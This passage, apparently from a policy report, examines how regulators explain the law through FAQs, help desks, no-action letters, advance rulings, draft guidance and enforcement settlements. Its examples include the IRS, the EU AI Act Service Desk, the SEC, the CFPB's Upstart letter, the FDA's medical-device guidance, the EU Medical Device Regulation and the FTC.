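Taxpayers still owe the tax itself. Suppose an FAQ leads a company to claim a deduction that lowers its tax by $10,000, and the deduction later proves invalid. The company has to pay the $10,000 plus interest, but it avoids the usual 20% penalty of $2,000. IRS staff may not rely on an FAQ to resolve a case, so a company can't count on one to win a dispute over the tax.

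The IRS keeps old versions of only the fact-sheet FAQs, so The Tax Adviser, a journal for accountants, recommends that taxpayers save copies of any others they rely on. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland pointed out in *IRS updates process for FAQs on new tax legislation* that the relief seems to cover only penalties tied to an underpayment of tax. A company that failed to file a form because of an FAQ might still have to pay a penalty. There seems to be no study of whether taxpayers have relied on FAQs more since 2021.

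A simple answer can be inaccurate even if it is dated and archived. *Simplexity* (2017), by the law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, showed that the IRS's plain-language tax publications sometimes present contested law as settled, add the agency's own interpretation or leave out exceptions. Their *Automated Legal Guidance* (2020) extended the criticism to online tools that ask a few questions and give an answer. Such a tool can seem more reliable than a leaflet because the answer looks personal.

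Simple answers may still be worth having, since few people can read the tax code. Blank and Osofsky worry mainly about fairness, because people with good advisers will hear about the exceptions that simple answers leave out. Others will follow the answers and may pay too much tax, or pay too little and get into trouble. Blank and Osofsky compared official explanations with the law, which shows that the problem exists but not how much money people lose.

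The European Commission's web page has the same problem, because it lists CV-sorting software as high-risk without qualification. A small vendor that reads only that page might drop a product or pay for unnecessary compliance work.

### The AI Act Service Desk

The European Commission launched the AI Act Service Desk and a website called the Single Information Platform on 8 October 2025. The law firm Reed Smith notes that Article 62 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to run such a platform. By the launch, the Act's first prohibitions had applied for eight months and its duties for general-purpose AI models for two.

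The platform has an FAQ, a searchable version of the Act and a Compliance Checker. Firms answer questions about their system in the checker, which, according to Latvijas Banka, helps identify their likely role and the duties that may apply. Firms can also send questions through an online form. The European Commission says a team of experts working closely with the AI Office answers them. At launch the site was available in English, French and German, with the other official EU languages promised for early 2026.

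The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) ran to 36 printed pages on the day of the launch. Officials compiled it from submissions and from questions asked at webinars for the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme for firms preparing for the Act. Firms that join the scheme are probably better informed than most, so the list may miss questions that a small vendor would ask.

In some answers, the European Commission admits what it doesn't know. It writes that its regulatory considerations on AI agents (systems that take actions on their own) "are only preliminary at this stage". But it still explains that the Act has no separate category for agents, that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and that an agent used in a high-risk area has to meet the high-risk rules.

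The FAQ could also mislead a reader who looked up only one answer. In April 2026 one answer gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties, while another described the Commission's proposal to delay them by up to 16 months. Both were correct, since the proposal was not yet law, but the first didn't mention that the date might change.

The Commission does not appear to have published a deadline for the desk's replies, or figures on how many questions the desk has received and answered. These figures would be easy to collect because the questions arrive through a form. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether the desk is building up a backlog like the EBA's.

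RPC describes the platform as a beta version that does not replace legal advice, and firms that rely on its answers get no legal protection for doing so. The desk offers a useful second opinion to vendors that have a lawyer, but it may be the best guidance available to those that don't.

The Commission set up a similar service for the Data Act, an EU law on access to data from connected products. In *Commission launches Data Act legal helpdesk*, dated 16 December 2025, it promises swift answers, especially for small firms, but sets no deadline. The helpdesk opened 95 days after the Data Act began to apply on 12 September, too late to help firms that wanted to comply from the first day.

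### How the SEC's no-action letters work

The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has answered individual firms' questions by letter for decades. A company, or more often its lawyer, writes to the SEC's staff when unsure whether a plan would break securities law. The SEC asks applicants to research the law first and include their findings in the request, and its staff generally refuse hypothetical questions and requests about unnamed companies. A firm therefore has to pay for most of a legal opinion before the SEC will look at its question, so the process is a poor substitute for a lawyer.

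The staff then analyse the facts and the law. If they grant the request, the SEC explains to investors, they write that they would not recommend enforcement action on the facts described. The letter covers only the staff's recommendation, and the commissioners can decide otherwise. The staff can also change their views, and may do so when the agency's leadership changes, as happened at the SEC with crypto-assets.

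Requests and replies normally become public under the eCFR rule *Publication of interpretative, no-action and certain exemption letters and other written communications*. A firm can ask the staff to keep its letter confidential for up to 120 days after the reply, which gives it a short head start on competitors. The staff sometimes let other firms rely on a letter if their facts are similar enough. Lawyers also read the published letters as a guide to the staff's thinking, so a reply gradually becomes guidance for many other firms.

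Courts don't have to follow no-action letters. In 2014, SEC staff told Walmart that they would not object if it left a shareholder's proposal about its sale of guns and other products out of its voting materials. The letter protected Walmart from the SEC, but the shareholder, a New York church called Trinity Wall Street, could still sue, and it won in the district court. An appeals court reversed that ruling in 2015.

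The staff can also stop answering. In November 2025 they said they would not respond to most requests about shareholder proposals during the coming season, citing limited resources and the large amount of existing guidance. Companies then had to rely on older letters and their own judgement.

Many similar questions can be a sign that the regulator should write a rule, as Kaplow's argument for rules implies. Around 1970, about four-fifths of the no-action letters from one SEC office dealt with whether shareholders could sell stock not registered with the agency. The SEC adopted general conditions for such sales in 1972, so many sellers no longer had to ask.

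People also disagreed about how formal the letters should be. In 1970 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) recommended that the SEC's regulations describe each step of the process. In a separate statement, Malcolm Mason warned that the Conference was moving too fast towards a formality that would destroy both effectiveness and fairness. He had a point, since every added safeguard takes time and an informal letter is useful largely because it comes quickly.

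### The lender Upstart and its letter

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has issued no-action letters to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart considered applicants' education and employment history as well as their credit records. Such data can be closely related to race or age, so Upstart risked breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending.

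In September 2017 the CFPB announced its first no-action letter, issued to the online lending platform Upstart, 19 months after adopting a policy for such letters. CFPB staff said they had no present intention of recommending action against Upstart under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The letter covered only the model described in Upstart's request and did not endorse any of the data it used. In return, Upstart had to report regularly on its loan applications, its lending decisions and how it reduced risks to consumers. The law firm Morrison & Foerster (2017) noted that the letter ran for three years and that Upstart had given the CFPB confidential details of its credit criteria and model.

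The CFPB published the results in 2019 in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart had compared its model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower in relative terms (about 17% instead of 20%, for example). Applicants with fairly low credit scores, between 620 and 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. Upstart also reported no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under its agreement with the CFPB.

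These figures are often the first evidence people cite for no-action letters, but they measure Upstart's model and don't show what effect the letter had. Measuring that effect would require knowing what Upstart would have done without the letter, and the CFPB later observed that other companies had similar models. Upstart also ran the tests itself, and the CFPB did not replicate them.

Later evidence on fairness was less reassuring. The CFPB recounts in its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025) that nonprofit groups objected to Upstart's use of educational data and that Upstart agreed to an independent monitor. The monitor found that the model led to significantly fewer approvals for Black applicants. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2019 results, because the monitor may have used a different test on a later version of the model. The two sides could not agree on how to assess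 compliance with the law, and the monitor ended the arrangement, so the question that had led Upstart to ask for a letter was still open years later.

The letter may also have given Upstart an advantage over its competitors. The CFPB renewed it in November 2020, and Upstart's shares began trading about two weeks later. Outsiders seem to have taken the letter as official approval of the model, although the CFPB had expressly said in the original letter that it wasn't. It's impossible to tell how much of Upstart's later success came from the letter rather than from a good product.

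Upstart's no-action letter ended because the company wanted to change its model faster than the CFPB could review it. On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the agency that it wanted to add a significant number of new variables, and the agency replied that it needed time to evaluate them. Upstart then asked to end the letter so that it could go ahead, and the CFPB did so on 8 June, eight weeks after the first notice. *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that the company cited the need to keep its risk models accurate and changing priorities at the agency. Upstart evidently valued the freedom to update its model more than the letter's protection. Other AI firms may well make the same choice, because a letter tied to a fixed description of a product is soon out of date if the product changes every few weeks.

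The programme was small and unstable. The CFPB had designed its 2016 policy to produce only a few letters a year. In 2019 it replaced that policy with a more generous one, under which the agency, not just its staff, promised not to act. Even so, the letters covered only four products and services, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The agency let the policy expire in September 2022, saying the policy had failed to promote innovation that benefits consumers, according to the bankers' association ICBA (2022).

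The CFPB introduced a stricter policy on 10 January 2025 and, under new leadership, withdrew it 122 days later, on 12 May (Federal Register, 2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals were not necessarily final, but no replacement seems to have followed.

The EU uses the term "no action letter" differently. The European Banking Authority addressed its August 2024 letter on banks' market risk rules to national authorities. The letter applies to a whole group of banks, so no bank has to ask for one. According to Mondaq, it stayed in place when the Commission postponed the underlying rules to 2027.

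### Why firms often prefer not to ask

Many tax authorities offer advance rulings, which tell a taxpayer before a transaction how the law applies to it. Firms are mostly not eager for these rulings, despite the protection they offer. In the United States, a ruling generally binds the IRS towards the taxpayer who requested it, as long as the facts in the request were accurate. This is much stronger protection than an SEC letter gives.

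The legal scholar Yehonatan Givati argues in *Resolving Legal Uncertainty: The Unfulfilled Promise of Advance Tax Rulings* (2009) that strategy is the main reason taxpayers seldom request these rulings. Requesting one puts the issue in front of the tax authority's specialists, and the taxpayer gives up the chance of never being audited or of an auditor missing the issue.

The same reasoning applies to a vendor of CV software. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor believes its tool is exempt from the high-risk rules, which would save it 100, and that the authority has a 50% chance of agreeing. If the vendor says nothing, it faces a 10% chance of inspection, and if the inspector disagrees, it loses the 100 and pays a penalty of 50. Staying silent is worth 100 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 150 = 92.5. Asking and complying with the answer is worth 50, because the vendor has an even chance of keeping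 the 100.

With these numbers, the vendor should ask only if the chance of an inspection is above 67%. If specialists are harder to convince than an ordinary inspector and would agree only 30% of the time, the threshold rises to 93%. Heavier fines would make asking more attractive, but at a 10% chance of inspection the penalty would have to reach 900, nine times the value of the exemption, to change the vendor's choice.

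A firm gives up little by asking a question if the regulator already watches it closely, as the AI Office watches the developers of the largest general-purpose models. A firm that hasn't built its product yet also has more reason to ask, because a refusal saves it the cost of building. Upstart may have asked the CFPB for a letter because it needed banks to lend through its platform and investors to buy the loans, and the letter probably reassured both.

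The firms that ask are therefore unlikely to be typical. They tend to be visible, well advised or fairly sure of a good answer, while firms with doubtful products keep quiet. A regulator that learns about the market mainly from the questions it receives could form too favourable a view of it.

Applying for a no-action letter can also reveal details of a firm's business to its competitors. In its application for a second letter, Upstart (2020) described how it matched borrowers with lenders and how much freedom each lender had over loan terms. Under its 2025 policy, the CFPB would have posted each application for 60 days of public comment, invited the applicant's competitors to apply for the same letter, and refused to approve a letter for just one firm. The policy also barred recipients from advertising their letters and generally excluded applications from former CFPB attorneys acting for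 firms.

Each of these conditions addressed a fair complaint about the Upstart letter, but together they removed most of the reasons to apply. A firm would have done the legal work, shown its plans to its rivals and then shared the benefit with them. Its letter would have expired after two years, and states and private plaintiffs could still have sued. One valuable protection was that if the CFPB ended a letter early, it would usually not punish the firm for what it had done while the letter was in force.

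Givati's account rests mainly on an analysis of incentives, and nobody seems to have tested it on AI firms. The EBA has received thousands of questions, which suggests that fear of exposure doesn't always stop people from asking. But those questions rarely reveal a secret product, and the EBA doesn't give the names of those who ask to their supervisors.

### General and individual answers compared

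| Service | Time to an answer | Who can use it | What the firm reveals | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBA Q&A | Target of nine months | Everyone | The question, but not its name to supervisors | None in law |
| IRS fact-sheet FAQ | None, once published | Everyone | Nothing | From some penalties, not from the tax |
| AI Act Service Desk | No published deadline | The firm that asked, or everyone if the answer goes into the FAQ | The question and an email address | None |
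| SEC no-action letter | Weeks to months | The firm that asked, sometimes others with similar facts | Its name and its plan, usually in public | Staff won't recommend action, but others can sue |
| CFPB letter under the 2025 policy (withdrawn) | More than 60 days | At least two firms | Its application, in public | The CFPB won't act for two years, but others can sue |
| US advance tax ruling | Months | The taxpayer that asked | The whole transaction, to the tax authority | Binds the IRS if the facts were accurate |

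General answers give firms more equal access to guidance, and a firm doesn't have to reveal anything to read them. They can be slower, though. A bank with a new question may wait nine months for the EBA, while an SEC letter can arrive within weeks. Individual answers offer more protection, but mostly to firms that can afford lawyers and don't mind showing the regulator their plans.

The IRS policy suggests that a regulator can give firms some protection when they rely on its general answers, without making those answers binding. The European Commission could try to do the same for the AI Act, for example by asking national authorities not to fine firms that followed a date-stamped answer in good faith. It could not promise this itself, because national authorities decide most fines. Such a promise would also make officials more careful about what they publish, so the answers might come later.

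It would be simpler to publish the desk's replies without naming the firms that asked. The next vendor with a searchable CV database could then read the answer instead of waiting for its own, and outsiders could check whether the desk treats similar products alike. Competitors might still be able to identify a firm if its product is novel. For those cases, the SEC's 120-day delay in publication would be a reasonable model. Regulatory sandboxes, including some state AI sandboxes in the US, can also grant firms temporary relief from certain rules.

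## Draft, comment and final guidance: evidence from medical devices

Medical devices offer better evidence on guidance than most fields. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) records when a firm applies to sell a high-risk device and when the agency approves it, so researchers can check whether approvals sped up after guidance came out. The FDA publishes most of its important guidance as a draft and takes comments before finalizing it, which is much slower than answering questions in an FAQ or a letter.

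### From agenda to final text

Each year the FDA's device centre lists the guidance it plans to produce in the fiscal year starting on 1 October. The lists originated in agreements over the fees that device makers pay for reviews, according to the FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*. The A-list contains the centre's priorities, and the B-list contains documents it will publish if it has the resources (FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*).

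Firms can use the agenda to decide whether to wait for guidance, but it does not commit the FDA to publishing every document listed. In 2025 the FDA said it would not develop four documents from the previous year's A-list, MedTech Dive reported. A firm that had postponed a product until one of them appeared would have delayed it without getting the guidance.

The FDA's regulation on good guidance practices, adopted in 2000, divides guidance into two levels. Level 1 documents give a first interpretation of a legal requirement, make more than minor changes to an existing interpretation, or deal with complex or highly controversial issues. The FDA normally publishes these as drafts and takes comments before issuing a final version. Level 2 documents describe existing practice or make minor changes. The FDA can use them at once and take comments afterwards.

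The FDA can also put a Level 1 document into effect immediately if it decides that asking for comments first is not feasible or appropriate. Companies objected to the device centre's 2011 procedure for doing this, according to Citeline's *CDRH Tries Again On Proposal For Rapidly Communicating Policy Changes*.

The FDA decides which level a document belongs to, so it can save time by calling a change minor. Stowe (2026), in *Regulatory must reads*, describes a notable shift towards Level 2 guidance at the device centre in early 2026 and warns that skipping prior comment often leads to uncertainty. Stowe works for Eurofins, which sells services to device makers, but the concern is reasonable. Comments are one of the few ways the FDA can find out that its guidance doesn't fit a product before firms have to use that guidance.

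### How long AI guidance takes

An AI device may improve when its maker retrains it on new data, but a significant change to an approved device normally requires another application. The maker can include a predetermined change control plan in its original application, describing the changes it intends to make and how it will assess them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

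Suppose a company sells software that detects tumours on scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software for a new type of scanner, provided the new version misses no more tumours than the old one on a fixed set of test scans. Retraining the software to detect a different disease would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to apply again.

Under a change control plan, the regulator reviews the method for making changes instead of each new version. This addresses the problem that led Upstart to give up its no-action letter, but it works only for changes the firm can foresee.

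The FDA published its draft guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024, about 20 months later. The final version was largely consistent with the draft, with some notable changes, according to the law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. A company that had followed the draft therefore probably had little to redo. The FDA issued the guidance again on 18 August 2025, as the law firm Knobbe Martens reported, 257 days after the December 2024 version.

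Broader guidance on AI devices is taking longer. The FDA left it off its priorities for fiscal 2023, which disappointed at least one industry lawyer, and added AI devices to its A-list of priorities a year later (Medtech Insight, *What A Difference A Year Makes; AI Makes The A-List*). The FDA published the draft on 6 January 2025. Its 67 pages cover a device's whole life, from design and data management to risks after sale (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*).

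The comment period closed in April 2025 with 48 submissions, according to Medmarc's *FDA Product Centers Collaborate on AI Draft Guidance*. Some commenters asked whether the guidance should apply to all AI or only to more advanced types. The FDA then put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026. It became a top priority only in the fiscal 2027 agenda, published on 1 October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The guidance still appeared to be a draft in early December 2026, 23 months after its publication. If the FDA finalizes it at the end of fiscal 2027, the wait will have been almost 33 months.

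Device makers probably act on draft guidance before the final version comes out. The FDA marks its drafts as not for implementation, but a firm that needs approval has a strong incentive to do what the agency seems to want, as Parrillo found. If many firms treat the draft as the rule, the delay harms them less than 23 months without any guidance would. But mistakes in the draft then do more harm, because firms have already designed products around them.

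Guidance on generative AI is at an even earlier stage. The FDA issued a discussion paper on 18 August 2026 (FDA, 2026) and received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency plans to publish draft guidance in fiscal 2027. If that draft comes out in September 2027 and takes as long to finalise as the one on change control plans, the final guidance will arrive in about May 2029.

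### The cost of being first

In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that pioneers, who apply before the FDA has settled how to judge a type of device, spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than later entrants. The study began as part of her doctoral thesis, *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), which sets out the data and methods.

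The thesis covers 847 high-risk devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, that firms submitted between 1977 and 2007 and the FDA later approved. They fall into 249 product codes, the FDA's narrow categories for devices with the same technology and use. Stern compared the first applicant in each code with the first firm to apply after that applicant won approval, because a firm that applied earlier couldn't have learned from the outcome. The comparison adjusted for the firm, the medical specialty, the date, priority review and the firm's experience with approvals.

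The 34% figure is the coefficient of 0.338 from a model of the logarithm of approval time, read directly as a percentage. The exact conversion gives about 40%, so 34% is slightly low.

Only the first entrant in a code had a clear delay, and the second and third did not take significantly longer than later entrants. Drugs showed the opposite pattern, with each successive entrant taking about 2% longer to be approved. Stern attributes the difference to drug trials following a standard sequence, while device trials can take many forms. The first firm with a new kind of device often doesn't know what evidence the FDA will want, and the FDA may not know either.

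The 7.2-month delay is about 16% of the 3.8 years that the average pioneer in the thesis had the market to itself. Stern (2017) estimates that the delay costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. A small firm may do better to wait for a larger one to establish what the FDA wants. In the thesis, small private companies made up 7–17% of pioneers in heart devices, depending on the definition, and 14–23% of later entrants, but the difference was at best borderline significant.

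### Is the technology or the procedure to blame?

Pioneers might take longer simply because FDA reviewers don't yet understand the technology. Stern could test this because the FDA sometimes gives a new product code to a device whose technology it already knows. For example, it had been approving implantable defibrillators since the mid-1980s, but from 1997 it gave new codes to some modified designs, such as models with two electrodes in the heart instead of one.

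Stern sorted heart devices into eight groups by function, such as defibrillators, stents and valves. Being first in a product code added 5.3 months to the estimated time, even after allowing for whether the device was the first in its group. Being first in its group reduced the estimated time by 1.1 months, although the first device in each group should have taken the longest if unfamiliar technology caused the delay.

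The second estimate is very imprecise because it rests on only eight first devices, one from each of eight groups. With a standard error of 5.6 months, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 12 months faster to 10 months slower. Stern (2017) concludes that approval times are largely unrelated to technological novelty. The thesis supports the narrower conclusion that a new product code brings a delay even when the technology is familiar. Unfamiliar technology might cause a separate delay.

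### What happened after the FDA published its criteria

Stern then looked at whether guidance shortened approvals. The thesis uses four guidance documents on heart devices, which together cover nine product codes.

| Guidance on | Published | Average approval time before | Average approval time after | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-eluting stents | March 2008 | 15.4 months | 8.8 months | 9 |
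| Catheter ablation devices | August 2008 | 14.3 months | 9.4 months | 7 |
| Heart valves | January 2010 | 11.8 months | 9.0 months | 6 |
| Intravascular stents | April 2010 | 13.5 months | 8.0 months | 42 |

Approval times fell in all four groups. After adjusting for differences between the applications, Stern estimated a fall of about 10 months, or 8.4 months excluding the first two entrants in each group. Comparing each application with two similar ones from product codes without guidance gave a more conservative estimate of 6.1 months, or 41%. Stern (2017) concludes that objective guidelines meaningfully reduced approval times.

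This is probably the most direct evidence that guidance speeds up reviews, but it is thin. Only 15 of the 64 applications came after guidance. The nine product codes also reflect only four FDA decisions to publish guidance. One document covered four stent codes, so anything else that sped up stent reviews in 2010 could have affected all four.

The FDA also chose when to publish. It can write clear criteria only once it understands a type of device, and that understanding might speed up reviews even without published guidance. By March 2008, for instance, five drug-eluting stents had reached the FDA, and it had approved four. The FDA may also be more likely to write guidance after a run of unusually slow reviews, when the next few would probably be faster anyway. Matching on past approval times helps with the second problem but does little about the first.

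The size of the effect is also a little suspicious. Second entrants avoided the pioneer's delay without guidance, yet guidance issued after several approvals appears to have saved about six more months, nearly as much as not being first. A first approval may resolve some questions and a written document others, but part of the six months may also have nothing to do with guidance.

Slow reviews may also be missing from the later data. Stern ended the main sample with applications from 2007 because, among more recent applications, only the fast ones would already have been approved. The guidance comparison has to use later applications because the first document dates from 2008. Comparing them with applications for other devices submitted at about the same time should reduce this bias but may not remove it.

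Even a real fall in approval time might overstate what firms gain, because the FDA measures approval time from the date a firm applies. If guidance leads a firm to spend four months on extra tests before applying, a review that is six months shorter gets the product to market only two months sooner. Faster reviews may also have a downside. In a separate study of high-risk heart devices, Stern (2017) found that shorter reviews were associated with a greater likelihood of adverse event reports. This is a reason not to judge guidance by speed alone, though it doesn't show that guidance made devices less safe.

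Most of these problems would make the effect look larger than it is, so six months is probably too high. Some effect still seems likely, because all four groups moved in the same direction and a firm that knows which tests the FDA wants can include them in its application instead of waiting to be asked.

The harder question for AI is whether a regulator should publish guidance before it has much experience with the products. Stern recommends earlier guidance and suggests that firms could help the FDA develop criteria before they apply. That may be right, but all four documents dealt with established products and set out what the regulator had learned from earlier applications. Their effects are much weaker evidence for issuing guidance on products that a regulator has hardly seen.

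### Why counting guidance documents proves little

Four documents are a very small sample. Comparing the total number of FDA guidance documents with the number of products approved over several decades can give very misleading results, even though it uses far more data.

Running totals never fall, so almost any two of them will appear closely related. Suppose the FDA publishes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 guidance documents in five successive years and approves 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 products. Approvals fall by one each time guidance rises by one, so the correlation between the yearly numbers is −1. But the running totals are 1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 documents and 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 products, and their correlation is +0.92.

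A bend in the curve can mislead in the same way. If approvals stay at 100 a year while guidance rises from 10 documents a year to 50, approvals per document fall from 10 to 2. A graph of total approvals against total guidance documents then flattens, making it look as if guidance has started to hold back innovation, even though firms are getting as many approvals as before.

More advanced methods test whether one series helps to predict the other, but they can't easily rule out a common cause. For example, when many firms develop a new kind of device, the FDA gets more applications and also has more reason to write guidance. *Impact of Regulatory Changes on Innovations in the Medical Device Industry* points out that regulatory changes often don't affect innovation immediately, so researchers also have to choose a time lag. A researcher who can choose among many lags will probably find one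 that fits. A simple count also gives a minor correction the same weight as the 67-page draft on AI.

*How does Regulatory Uncertainty Shape the Innovation Process?* examines the FDA's 2007 report on its approach to nanomedicine, which uses extremely small particles to treat or diagnose disease. The study found that regulatory uncertainty slowed the move from research to technical applications, particularly on emerging topics. This fits the theory that firms wait when they expect regulators to clarify the rules later. The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI could have a similar effect. But the financial crisis began at about the same time as the nanomedicine report and may have led investors to avoid the newest research.

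### Europe's duties came before the guidance

The FDA wrote its heart-device guidance under a law that had been in force for decades. The EU, by contrast, introduced stricter duties in its Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, and left much of the explanation for later. The regulation requires more clinical evidence and closer monitoring after sale, and puts most medical software in a higher risk class than before. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation authorised by a national government to assess products. The notified bodies also had to qualify again under the new rules.

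The system was not ready in time. Svempe (2024), in *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software*, recounts that the head of the industry association MedTech Europe warned in April 2019 that there were too few notified bodies and that devices could run short. The duties were due to apply in May 2020, but that April the EU postponed them by a year because of the pandemic. In 2023 it gave makers of existing devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to comply, depending on the device's risk. As Svempe points out, the 2023 extension did not help new devices. They had to meet the stricter rules at once, while established competitors could stay on sale with their old certificates.

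Some guidance came very late. A maker can avoid running its own clinical trial by proving that its device is equivalent to one that already has clinical evidence. For software, the regulation requires the two devices to have similar algorithms, which could mean comparing their code. In April 2020 the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of national authorities, explained that makers need to compare only what the algorithms do and how well they perform clinically. This guidance came about a month before the regulation was originally due to apply, and about 13 months before the postponed date. Even 13 months could be too short for a firm to run a trial if it learned from the guidance that it needed one.

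Manufacturers complained about the regulation. Svempe cites a survey by Climedo Health, which sells software for clinical studies, in which 81% of respondents called the regulation challenging and 70% named cost as their greatest challenge. MedTech Europe reported that certification times had doubled to 13–18 months. In a 2010 survey of more than 200 medical technology companies, 75% had rated their regulatory experience in the EU as very good or excellent, compared with 16% for the FDA.

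These surveys probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Companies have an interest in describing rules as burdensome while lawmakers consider changing them, and those with the most trouble are the most likely to reply. But the European Commission's own evaluation also found certification too complex and costly, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the regulation.

Azamatov, Sadenova and Boldyryev (2026), in *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, review the evidence up to October 2026. They report median certification times of about 19–22 months, and surveys in which manufacturers said they were moving first approvals and launches out of the EU. They also found that the market for the highest-risk devices was growing more slowly than the market for digital health products, most of which are in lower risk classes. Regulation could explain the difference, but demand for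 digital products might have grown faster anyway.

Their most precise figure on innovation comes from an economic model of what would happen if the EU gave makers of the highest-risk devices three extra years of patent-like protection. Development aimed at the EU would rise by 13.5% if the EU were the only market, or by 5.6% if firms could also sell in the US. These estimates show how much firms might respond to compensation for delay, not how much innovation the regulation has prevented, let alone how much late guidance has.

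### Late guidance or stricter rules?

Two of the regulation's requirements show why it's hard to tell these effects apart. One refers to "similar algorithms", and nobody could be sure whether that meant similar code until the authorities explained it, so guidance made a difference. The other requires makers of implants and the highest-risk devices who want to rely on a competitor's evidence to have a contract giving them continuing access to the competitor's technical files. This requirement is clear, but few companies will agree to show a rival their files, and guidance can't change that.

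The shortage of notified bodies is a third cause of delay. If notified bodies can assess 1,000 devices a year and makers submit 1,500, the backlog grows by 500 a year even if everyone understands the rules. Svempe's review of 34 papers lists all three problems separately, citing 18 papers for increased expenses, 13 for the shortage of notified bodies and 8 for lack of guidance. These counts reflect how often researchers wrote about each problem and don't measure how much damage it did.

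Stricter rules may also be worth some delay. Svempe cites a 2016 study that found more safety problems and recalls among devices approved first in the EU. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, estimated that the EU could benefit from more testing before sale, while US policy was about right. However, a research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, presents evidence that deregulating some US devices sped up innovation and could improve safety. Late guidance seems harder to justify than strict rules, unless the regulator uses the extra time to learn something.

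Certification delays caused by missing guidance should shrink as guidance comes out, while those caused by stricter testing should remain. EU authorities have published a great deal of guidance since 2020, but the certification times reported in 2026 are longer than the 13–18 months reported earlier. Missing guidance is therefore probably no longer the main cause of delays. However, the two figures come from different sources, and makers may have left their most difficult devices until last.

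A better test would compare devices within the EU. Suppose certification took 8 months under the old rules and now takes 15 months for devices that stayed in the same risk class and 20 months for those that moved up. The 5-month difference would roughly measure the effect of moving to a stricter class. The 7-month increase shared by both groups would still combine the effects of generally tighter rules, the queue and the late guidance. To isolate the effect of the guidance, researchers would need to compare similar devices in the same class that received guidance at different times.

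Nobody seems to have done this yet, partly because notified bodies have not had to publish the necessary figures. Azamatov and colleagues note that from 25 February 2027 notified bodies will have to meet time limits for each stage of certification and publish how long their assessments take and what they cost. Makers of AI devices face a similar overlap of new rules, because their high-risk duties under the AI Act begin on 2 August 2028, when many may still be waiting for certificates under the Medical Device Regulation.

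## Enforcement cases as a source of interpretation

Regulators also explain the law by enforcing it. When an agency publishes a complaint or settlement, other firms study it to work out what the agency objects to. The explanation always comes too late for the firm in the case, which has already acted, but its competitors may still have time to change their practices if they can tell what the case means.

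### What a competitor can infer

A settlement shows what one firm agreed to, which may differ from what the law requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fighting an agency costs $2 million in legal fees, losing costs another $1 million, and settling costs $800,000. A firm with a 90% chance of losing expects to pay $2.9 million if it fights, and a firm with a 30% chance expects to pay $2.3 million. Both settle because it costs less, so a competitor reading the two settlements can't tell which firm the agency had a strong case against.

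It can also be hard to tell which facts in a case led the regulator to act. In February 2023 the crypto exchange Kraken paid the SEC $30 million and closed its US staking service, in which customers earned rewards for locking up crypto-assets to help run a network. Kraken had pooled its customers' assets and advertised returns of up to 21%. Competitors could not be sure whether the SEC objected to staking in general or to the way Kraken ran and sold it. More than two years later, SEC staff said that several common forms of staking fall outside securities law.

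Firms also see only the cases an agency chooses to bring. Suppose an agency investigates 20 vendors of CV-sorting software and settles with five, four of which trained their models on past hiring decisions. Other vendors may conclude that the agency objects to such data. But if 12 of the 15 vendors it cleared had also used such data, the rate is 80% among both the settled and the cleared vendors, and the data probably wasn't the problem. Outsiders rarely learn about the cleared vendors, because agencies seldom announce that they have cleared a company.

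### Privacy settlements as a body of law

The strongest defence of learning from settlements comes from US privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and since the late 1990s has used that power against companies that mishandle personal data. *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (Solove and Hartzog, 2014) argues that the FTC's settlements work much like common law, which judges build up one case at a time.

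Of the 154 privacy complaints reviewed, all but six ended in a settlement, and just one case had produced a judicial opinion. Companies had little reason to fight, because most paid no fine and those that settled did not have to admit wrongdoing. The burden came after the settlement, as parts of the order lasted 20 years in 86 of the cases, and breaking an order could cost a company up to $16,000 per violation.

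The FTC publishes each complaint with the proposed order and normally takes comments for 30 days. According to former officials whom Solove and Hartzog contacted, staff cited earlier cases in internal memos proposing new ones, and companies' lawyers cited them to the staff. The orders also became more specific over time. A company might have to list its security risks, train its staff, put someone in charge and pay for an independent assessment every two years. These requirements give other companies something like a checklist.

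The FTC had few other options. Its procedure for writing rules on unfair and deceptive practices was so burdensome that, by 2010, it had not started a new rule that way in 32 years. It therefore picked cases to send a message. One former FTC attorney recalled that the agency might wait to see whether an order got national attention, and bring more cases or send warning letters if the order didn't.

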